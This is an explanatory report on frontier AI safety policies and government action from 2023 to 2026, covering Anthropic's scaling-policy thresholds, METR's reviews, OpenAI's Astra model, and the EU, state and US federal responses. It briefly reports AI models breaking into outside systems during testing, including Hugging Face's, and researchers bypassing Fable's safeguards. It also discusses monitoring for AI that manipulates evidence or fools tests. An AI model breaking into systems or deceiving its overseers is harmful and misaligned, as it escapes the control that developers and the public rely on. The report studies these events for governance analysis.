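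Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, or merely secretive. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's paper also make a conditional promise, but they cooperate until they see one firm break away. Anthropic carries on by default and must delay only when it has good evidence about all its competitors. Companies keep their newest models private, so Anthropic will often lack that evidence. After a level jump at a rival, it might not know whether it was ahead.

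Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1, in April, clarified the automated research threshold and stated that the company could pause even when the policy didn't require it. Later that month, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and changed the automated research threshold again. It also guaranteed an unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with ordinary clearance would have received one.

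Such frequent revision suits a technology that changes quickly, and Anthropic publicly explains each change. The process looks a little like adaptive regulation, except that the company being regulated proposes the changes and its own board approves them.

### Was it right to drop the promise?

Critics argue that Anthropic gave up its main promise just as it was beginning to constrain the company. In 2023 Anthropic had committed to pause whenever its ability to build stronger models outran its safety measures, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to. It wrote in a footnote to the original policy that catastrophic risk from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours". The policy allowed substantially looser rules only in an emergency such as a rogue state racing towards global catastrophe, and Anthropic would consult governments first.

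The timing supports the critics. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out an earlier threshold for automated research. It also conceded in version 3 that the situation it feared, in which a careful company stops and careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore changed its promise before finding out whether competitors would respond to a pause, because it expected that keeping the promise would be harmful.

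Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, and the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI defend the change by arguing that a promise a company won't keep is worse than no promise. Governments may delay legislation because they believe the company has the problem under control, and staff may feel pressure to conclude that a model falls just short of a threshold. Anthropic says it was also tempted to define the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily comply. It chose instead to admit that it could not meet them.

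This defence is strong if Anthropic would have broken the promise anyway, but weaker if the promise was still influencing decisions, as Anthropic says its policy did with ASL-3. The record fits the earlier point that a company will rewrite such a promise once it becomes too hard to keep. Anthropic acted on its threshold when the safeguards were manageable, and rewrote the policy when it expected to be unable to meet the next set. That pattern is consistent with both an honest correction and a retreat under commercial pressure.

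The replacement goals are easier to achieve. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of them by launching research projects on ambitious security methods and completing an internal report on data retention. Both are useful, but a company can do them without holding back a model.

OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it may weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that weakening them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would therefore consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had released a similar one.

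Fortune also contrasted this with OpenAI's earlier refusal to release anything above "medium" risk. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so a more dangerous model could qualify if its safeguards were good enough. The exception for rivals matters more because one careless developer can justify a lower standard at OpenAI, although the public announcement would give critics a chance to object. In a similar situation, Anthropic would not have to lower its safeguards, but it would not have to delay its model either.

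### OpenAI's Critical threshold in practice

These documents show what companies intended and how their intentions changed, but they are poor evidence of what a company does when a model reaches a threshold. One of OpenAI's models reached one in the summer of 2026.

For a Critical model, OpenAI's written framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In 2025 OpenAI had no such model and expected to update the framework before it did. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. It had released its first model with High cyber abilities only six months earlier.

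Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that on 18 August OpenAI was still rewriting the framework it had promised to update, much of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. Less than three months earlier, OpenAI (2026) had called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and said its safeguards were good enough for release.

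In between, OpenAI accepted substantial delays and expense despite close competition. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models and a longer delay to its largest planned training run, which restarted on 28 August. The company also required automated monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and estimated that this added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

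It is hard to know how much of this to credit to the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that, shortly beforehand, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI links the two-week pause to that break-in, which may have persuaded managers more than a test result did.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on what "halt" means, because it continued some Astra training under stricter controls while keeping other work paused. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the company's obligation as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place. The framework allows work to resume once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, but the company decides what is adequate without needing outside approval.

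An earlier dispute involved similar wording. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported a watchdog group's allegation that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it released a coding model that February. The group argued that a model with High cyber abilities required safeguards against its own misbehavior. In its framework, OpenAI requires those safeguards before using such a model widely inside the company, but it describes the danger as arising "in conjunction with" an ability to work for long periods without human direction. OpenAI denied the violation, arguing that the model lacked this second ability.

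Even who carries out the tests can be disputed. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) described a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July, weeks before it announced its concerns about Astra. OpenAI replied that the team still existed.

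## One threshold that was met: Anthropic and automated AI research, 2026

On 10 November 2026, three months after OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the automated research threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It did not name a model that had met the threshold. Unlike OpenAI's threshold, which concerned one dangerous ability, this one concerns the speed of AI progress as a whole. Anthropic expected AI to double the pace at which its models improve, so this is a rare case of a company applying a written trigger to a change in the speed of AI progress.

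### What counts as doubling

Anthropic worries about automated research partly because it could bring on every other danger on its list much sooner. Version 3.4 of the policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. One, the replacement route, requires models that could do the work of all Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five.

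The acceleration route requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at double the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and double the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. Because the comparison is with a period before AI contributed much, a fast pace cannot come to look normal just by lasting, in the way that high unemployment did under the American trigger for extended unemployment benefits.

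Doubling the pace of progress squares the yearly gain, because gains multiply from one year to the next. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and a threefold gain from better methods, so effective compute grows ninefold. A company working at double speed fits two such years into one, so its effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9) in a single year.

If computing power still only triples each year, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 27. That is three ordinary years of improvement in one (3 × 3 × 3), so methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers must speed up by even more, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the rate of discovery rises with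 the square root of labour. Making methods improve two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times as much research labour.

Cotra raises this to about ten because researchers who work faster also use up the easy improvements faster. The figure is very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models. If these numbers are roughly right, the threshold is a late warning, since AI would already be doing the equivalent of most of the research by the time overall progress doubled. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements. It had not added any, which left this threshold with no safety buffer below it.

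The July revision of the definition dealt with a case in which AI makes progress much faster than it would be without AI, but the overall pace stays the same because other sources of progress dry up. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the pace might then continue instead of accelerating. It wants to detect when AI starts rapidly improving itself, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The decision is reasonable for that purpose, but it means that AI could take over much of the research without meeting the acceleration route.

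### The August report, public and private

Anthropic had been warned that it might be looking for the wrong thing. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report, which had concluded that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it. The report relied partly on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. The report also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR recommended reporting more leading indicators, which are measures that change before the finished models do.

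Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the company's models as of 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2", too little to meet the threshold. According to SiliconANGLE, the company was less confident of this than before. Anthropic attributed the faster progress of 2025 to factors other than AI, but thought its models had been important in sustaining that pace since then.

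Staff at METR could also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", and the public wording played down that possibility.

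METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

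The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. "Less than a factor of 2" accurately described the central estimate, but METR's suggested wording, "roughly two", would have been more informative. The policy attached consequences to the exact number, so Anthropic had an interest in which side of it the estimate fell.

If Anthropic did cross the threshold by 15 July, it announced this at least 118 days later. At the doubled pace in the policy's example, effective compute would have grown about fourfold in that time. The first version of the policy, from 2023, required new tests after any fourfold increase in effective compute.

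### Eleven weeks inside the company

On the same day as its review, METR published a separate assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

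The main public evidence came from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's August report, public version | Less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from the private version | 1.97 |
| METR's estimate from AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
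| METR's estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment for Anthropic | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

None of these figures settles whether Anthropic had met the threshold. The interval around 1.9 includes 2 but also values well below it, and the other analyses range from almost no acceleration to nearly triple the old pace. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to standard tests than those of other companies.

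Anyone who looked only at released models could have mistaken the change in the rate of progress for a one-time jump in level. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the public scores alone fit a single step up when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with the pace otherwise unchanged, but that explanation fails once internal models are included. Adding the latest internal models also raised the estimated speed-up to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier system card (the document a company publishes about a model's abilities and risks). A regulator with access only to released models would have had good reason to wait for more evidence.

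The policy's threshold also depends on what caused the speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times. The AI Futures Project used the same figure when it brought its forecasts forward. The policy doesn't require AI to account for the whole doubling, so an 80% share would be enough if the overall pace reached twice the old one.

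METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and most of its evidence concerned tasks with clear right answers. Progress on such tasks may not carry over to messier work. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the information could help other developers move faster. The reason is plausible, particularly for a company worried about a race. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore know that METR based its judgment on more than the index, but cannot tell how they would have weighed the rest of the evidence.

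The terms at least let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but a reviewer who needs permission to publish is in a weaker position if the findings are unwelcome.

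### Three filings in fifteen days

Anthropic announced its decision in the documents for its planned sale of shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions.

On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its two reports on 5 November. The next day Cotra, who works at METR but had not taken part in the assessment or seen the redacted evidence, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have met the threshold already. She argued that METR had found capabilities improving about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI, and that this was close to what the policy describes.

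Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, is dated 9 November. Anthropic did not believe the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and the model did not seem close to replacing the research staff. One day later, in the third version of the filing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It also removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

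The system card and the filing are consistent, since Mythos 5.2 can fall short of the threshold while the company expects its successors, together with its whole research programme, to double the pace. But someone who read only the system card would have thought the threshold had not yet been met. By 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

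The news came in a share offering, which may matter. American law lets investors sue over misleading statements or omissions in such documents, so Anthropic had a reason to disclose the change promptly that its own policy did not provide. The disclosure could also serve the company's interests, since a faster pace of research is a safety warning but can look like good news to an investor. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the original filing as saying that the core business plan is to "close the loop" by having AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails.

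### Observing and expecting

The word "expect" allowed Anthropic to act before its measurements had settled the question. Suppose the pace of progress doubles on 1 January and then stays constant. A company that measures its average pace over the previous twelve months will find a speed-up of only 1.5 times on 1 July, because half of that period came before the change. It won't measure a full doubling until the end of December, by which time it will have made as much progress as two years at the old rate would have produced.

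Real delays can be longer. A benchmark score appears only after researchers have developed new methods and trained a model with them. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that much of its evidence came from such lagging indicators. If the policy had required an observed doubling, the company could have argued for months that a factor of 1.9 did not meet the threshold.

Expectations are much harder for outsiders to check. METR lists forecasts of future models' scores among the evidence it could not describe, and Anthropic's filing does not specify which models the company had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Brinsa complains that "the public got the verdict without the evidence". Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the full assessment without giving it to competitors.

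The same difficulty would arise if a company expected too little. A cautious company can use the word "expect" to declare a threshold met early, but a reluctant one can predict that the acceleration is about to fade, and outsiders would have no forecasts to dispute this with. Outsiders could not check the judgment made in November, which was cautious. Later judgments may not be, especially if meeting the threshold would force the company to stop.

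Ten days after the third filing, Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. A future trigger of this kind will therefore probably depend even more on companies' internal data and forecasts. A law could reduce this problem by requiring companies to submit their forecasts to an independent body in advance. Evaluators could later compare the forecasts with what happened, and keep them confidential while they were still useful to rivals.

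### What the threshold required

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to halt anything, since version 3 had dropped the original promise to pause. For automated research, version 3.4 lists measures that Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do:

- ambitious projects to protect its systems against the world's best-resourced attackers
- "eyes on everything", meaning full records of critical AI development work, which AI then searches for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or by AI systems
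- systematic tests of its models' tendencies, including attempts to fool the tests
- an internal team better at getting past its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses
- Risk Reports on all this work, subject to review by at least one disinterested outside expert

Anthropic had started on several of these before November. Announcing a trigger in advance should encourage such early work. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed its goal of better internal testing on 6 October, almost three months early. It had built an automated system for attacking its safeguards and compared the results with those of bug bounties run between April and September. But that comparison covered protections against biological weapons, so it is poor evidence that Anthropic could control a rapid acceleration in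 AI research.

The security projects moved more slowly. In May, Anthropic postponed the first phase of one from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on more general improvements. After early discussions, it also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. The postponement may well have been sensible, but a safeguard that takes two years to build is of little use when the company's assessment of a threshold changes from "not met" to "met" in three months.

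The policy's recommendations for the whole industry are stricter. At this threshold, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that not even its chief executive could misuse the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models do not have dangerous goals. Anthropic warns that AI may by then be doing much of the analysis behind such arguments, so reviewers should consider whether an AI system has manipulated the evidence. Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposes principles for legislation.

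Anthropic's promise to delay if it is clearly ahead could still apply. The expected models behind the November decision might be enough to trigger it, but only if Anthropic also had clear evidence that no competitor would soon match them. METR's estimates do not provide that evidence, because a lower speed-up when other developers are included does not show what those developers are about to build.

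The rule on outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports contains a similar uncertainty. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, which asks them to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report. But the review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold, while the acceleration route depends on the pace of progress across many models. Anthropic can therefore meet the threshold without identifying any model that makes the review compulsory.

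In the November filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and that further reports would follow. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was not slowing development broadly in August, although it was keeping one stronger model in-house. It has since begun to publish more about its research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces measures of how much research AI performs, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access similar to its own risk assessors'.

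The policy requires the next Risk Report by mid-February 2027. If Anthropic still attributes the acceleration to its research programme as a whole by then, a heavily redacted report may get outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it.

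## What governments did: standing laws and improvised action, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic decided that it had met its automated research threshold, and no public authority had to agree. The European Union, California and New York had all passed laws covering the most capable models before 2026. The US federal government had not, so when AI hacking ability jumped in April 2026, its officials had to improvise.

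### How ChatGPT changed the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems mainly by what they were for. A program that ranked job applicants was high-risk, so its maker would have to test and document it, while a spam filter faced almost no duties. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, did not fit this scheme because the same model could do both jobs.

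The EU could still add rules for general-purpose AI to its AI Act because the law had not passed yet. EU governments had already started adding general-purpose AI to the text, and in June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for the companies that make such models. France, Germany and Italy resisted that November, arguing that these companies should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Parliament and the governments reached a deal in December 2023. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later.

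That was 32 months after ChatGPT appeared. If AI's time horizon doubled every seven months, as METR first estimated, it grew more than twentyfold in that time. The timing was also lucky, because if the Act had passed in early 2022, the Commission would have had to propose a new law to cover general-purpose models.

### A compute threshold with two ways to correct it

The Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will, and may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. Unless that argument succeeds, the developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

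A common rule of thumb puts training compute at

6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the numbers the model adjusts as it learns. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model, released in January 2025, on an earlier one that used about 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. R1 nevertheless performed about as well as OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, on tests of mathematics and coding.

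R1 did so by reasoning at length before answering, and the threshold does not count the computation used for that reasoning. The EU's trigger therefore misses some capable models, consistent with Leicht's objection to compute thresholds. It also includes models that are no longer remarkable. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations by mid-2025.

The Commission can correct both errors without a new law. It can change the threshold, and the change takes effect unless the Parliament or the member governments object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. It can also designate a single model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The grounds for designation include the model's test results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and how many people and businesses use it.

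The power to change the threshold renews every five years unless the Parliament or the governments object, so a deadlock leaves it in place. In the United States, by contrast, a deadlock in Congress ended the law on sharing cyber warnings. Designation is closer to what Hart's theory recommends because it names who decides cases the law did not foresee. But someone at the Commission still has to notice the model and be willing to act.

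A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign the safety chapter must write a framework covering four dangers (chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation) and must also look for others. They have two to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. But companies still define their own risk levels, so the code shares some of the weaknesses of voluntary frameworks. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that the code calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining it.

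The largest revision so far loosened the law. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, to August 2028. The first of these duties would otherwise have begun six days after the amendment took effect. A practical reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late. The amendment also banned apps that make fake nude images of people.

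The Commission had proposed the amendment only eight months earlier, which is fast for EU legislation. Legislators had a hard deadline because the duties would have started if they did nothing. But the amendment gave companies more time during a year when AI was improving unusually fast, so a law that can be changed quickly does not necessarily keep up with AI.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework, review it every year and explain any important change within 30 days. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. On that basis, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model in February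 2026.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. A rule that applied only when models were released would not cover those risks.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report incidents. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will report every year.

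California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions in SB 53. This is adaptive regulation, but its last step is weak because the legislature has to pass any change. After a level jump in January, almost a year could pass before a recommendation, and longer before a vote. SB 53 would help officials learn about a jump, but it gives nobody the power to hold back a dangerous model, so officials would need other powers to respond.

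### Six federal actions in five months

According to Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully*, President Trump cancelled President Biden's 2023 order in his first week back in office, ending its reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. His administration also dropped a rule that would have controlled exports of model weights. When Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, on 7 April 2026, federal officials had no written rule for when to act.

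| Action | Delay | Legal basis | Published? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements, May | Within seven weeks of Mythos | Agreements with companies | The Commerce Department announced them | Government testing continued |
| Executive order, 2 June | 56 days after Mythos | The president's general powers | Yes | The August framework |
| Export controls, 12 June | 3 days after the models' release | Export regulations | No, but Bloomberg obtained the letter | Government lifted them on 30 June |
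| Limit on GPT-5.6, 26 June | None; officials asked before release | A request | OpenAI disclosed it | Full release on 9 July |
| Voluntary framework, 4 August | 119 days after Mythos | The June order | No | Still secret in mid-October |
| White House Accord, 29 September | About eight weeks after a third company reported a break-in by its AI | None | Yes | No end date |

The May agreements let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that officials also renegotiated older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The government could start quickly because CAISI already existed. The Biden administration had created it under another name, and it had kept testing models even though people expected the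 new administration to shift its focus to speeding up AI.

The executive order nearly failed. The White House cancelled the signing ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). David Sacks, the White House's former AI chief, had telephoned Trump that morning and reportedly passed on industry worries that a voluntary review could turn into licensing.

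Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June. The leaked draft had given the government up to 90 days with a model, but the final order reduced this to 30 days before a developer shares the model with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using a secret test of their hacking ability. The White House's text of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, includes a clause stating that it cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing.

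So the order created a trigger whose level was secret. Secrecy reduces one of the two problems in the trap Leicht describes, because it makes it harder for developers to train a model to score just below the limit. But it worsens the other, because companies can't plan for a limit they don't know. Officials may share their assessments with developers, but the public can't check whether officials treat similar models alike.

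### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defending computer networks. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from using either version. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both for everybody.

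Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. According to Sacks, as reported in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the bypass could make a cyber weapon work, and the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks accused the company of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

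Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account. The company understood that someone had asked the model to read code and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor weaknesses. It complained that the letter had not specified the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every model the company tested, including the small, older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one working attack demonstration in Amazon's report.

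Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but the claim is specific enough for Amazon and the government to check. If the claim is right, the alarm about Fable's added danger was false. The government might still reasonably have worried that a small hole in the safeguards of such a capable model would lead to a bigger one.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls four days later, and Fable returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless programming requests. The company had also promised to give officials earlier access to its models, warn them quickly of misuse and supply computing power for government research. Outsiders can't tell which of these promises the government required. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials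 had been making sure of Fable's "alignment" with American interests, but that wording does not specify a standard (Fortune, 2026).

### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department used a type of letter that tells one company it needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security, a law and policy site, notes that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before.

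Under the export regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But Fable's users send questions and receive answers while the model's weights stay on the company's computers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is probably not a release. The department decided in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as a release. It also exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, although an engineer can work backwards from it to the source code.

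The department could reply that a foreign company can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. Or, as Rozenshtein suggests, it could treat the dangerous answers themselves as controlled technology. The second argument is stronger for answers that would help build a cyber weapon, but the department would struggle to use it to justify blocking every foreigner from every answer. Another problem is that the regulation cited in the letter concerns military intelligence users linked to countries such as Russia and China, while the order covered foreigners from anywhere.

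A customer sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended. The order worked despite the legal doubts because Anthropic complied within hours. Those doubts would matter more if a company refused and asked a court to decide.

### From a request to an accord

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to limit the launch to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a source who explained that the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. About 20 companies got access on 26 June. OpenAI had shown the model to officials for a month and had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

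OpenAI agreed to the request because it saw this as the best route to a wide launch, but wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default. After further testing, the administration cleared the model on 7 July, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and the public could use it two days later.

Officials soon began choosing which companies would get early access to future models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report. A White House official told CNBC that the government did not approve releases. This is hard to reconcile with the account of one of Axios' sources, who said Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve GPT-5.6 before its launch.

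On 4 August the White House presented the voluntary framework that the June order had called for. It reportedly covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that are state-of-the-art and a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined what counts as state-of-the-art or as a risk to national security (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). The companies agreed to the framework, but the administration did not plan to publish it.

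The framework reportedly asks developers to hand over a model when it is nearly ready to launch, so a review would find a capability jump late, after the company may already have been using the model. The company's own staff would reportedly have limited access during the review, which partly addresses internal use that a rule about release would not cover. Models that anyone can download appear to be outside the framework, so a jump in a Chinese open-weight model would not lead to a review.

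Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. By then, three of the companies had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during testing. The accord sets out four layers of control: companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, have an outside auditor check it again, and have independent board members oversee all of this (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

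The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told companies to police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start". The four layers might detect a jump in AI capability sooner, but the accord specifies no capability or event that would oblige a company to stop.

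### What improvisation gained and cost

The best argument for what the administration did is speed. The EU took 32 months after ChatGPT's release to impose binding duties, while the Commerce Department withdrew a model three days after its release. Officials could also respond to facts that a rule-maker might not have foreseen. In June, the problem was a way around the model's safeguards, which a capability threshold would not have detected. Once officials were satisfied, they could reverse the decision in weeks.

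Officials were worried about hackers, but the legal power they had covered only foreigners. Applied as written, it would have left American criminals with access while barring some of the Anthropic researchers who might have fixed the problem. Everyone lost access only because the company had no way to check nationality.

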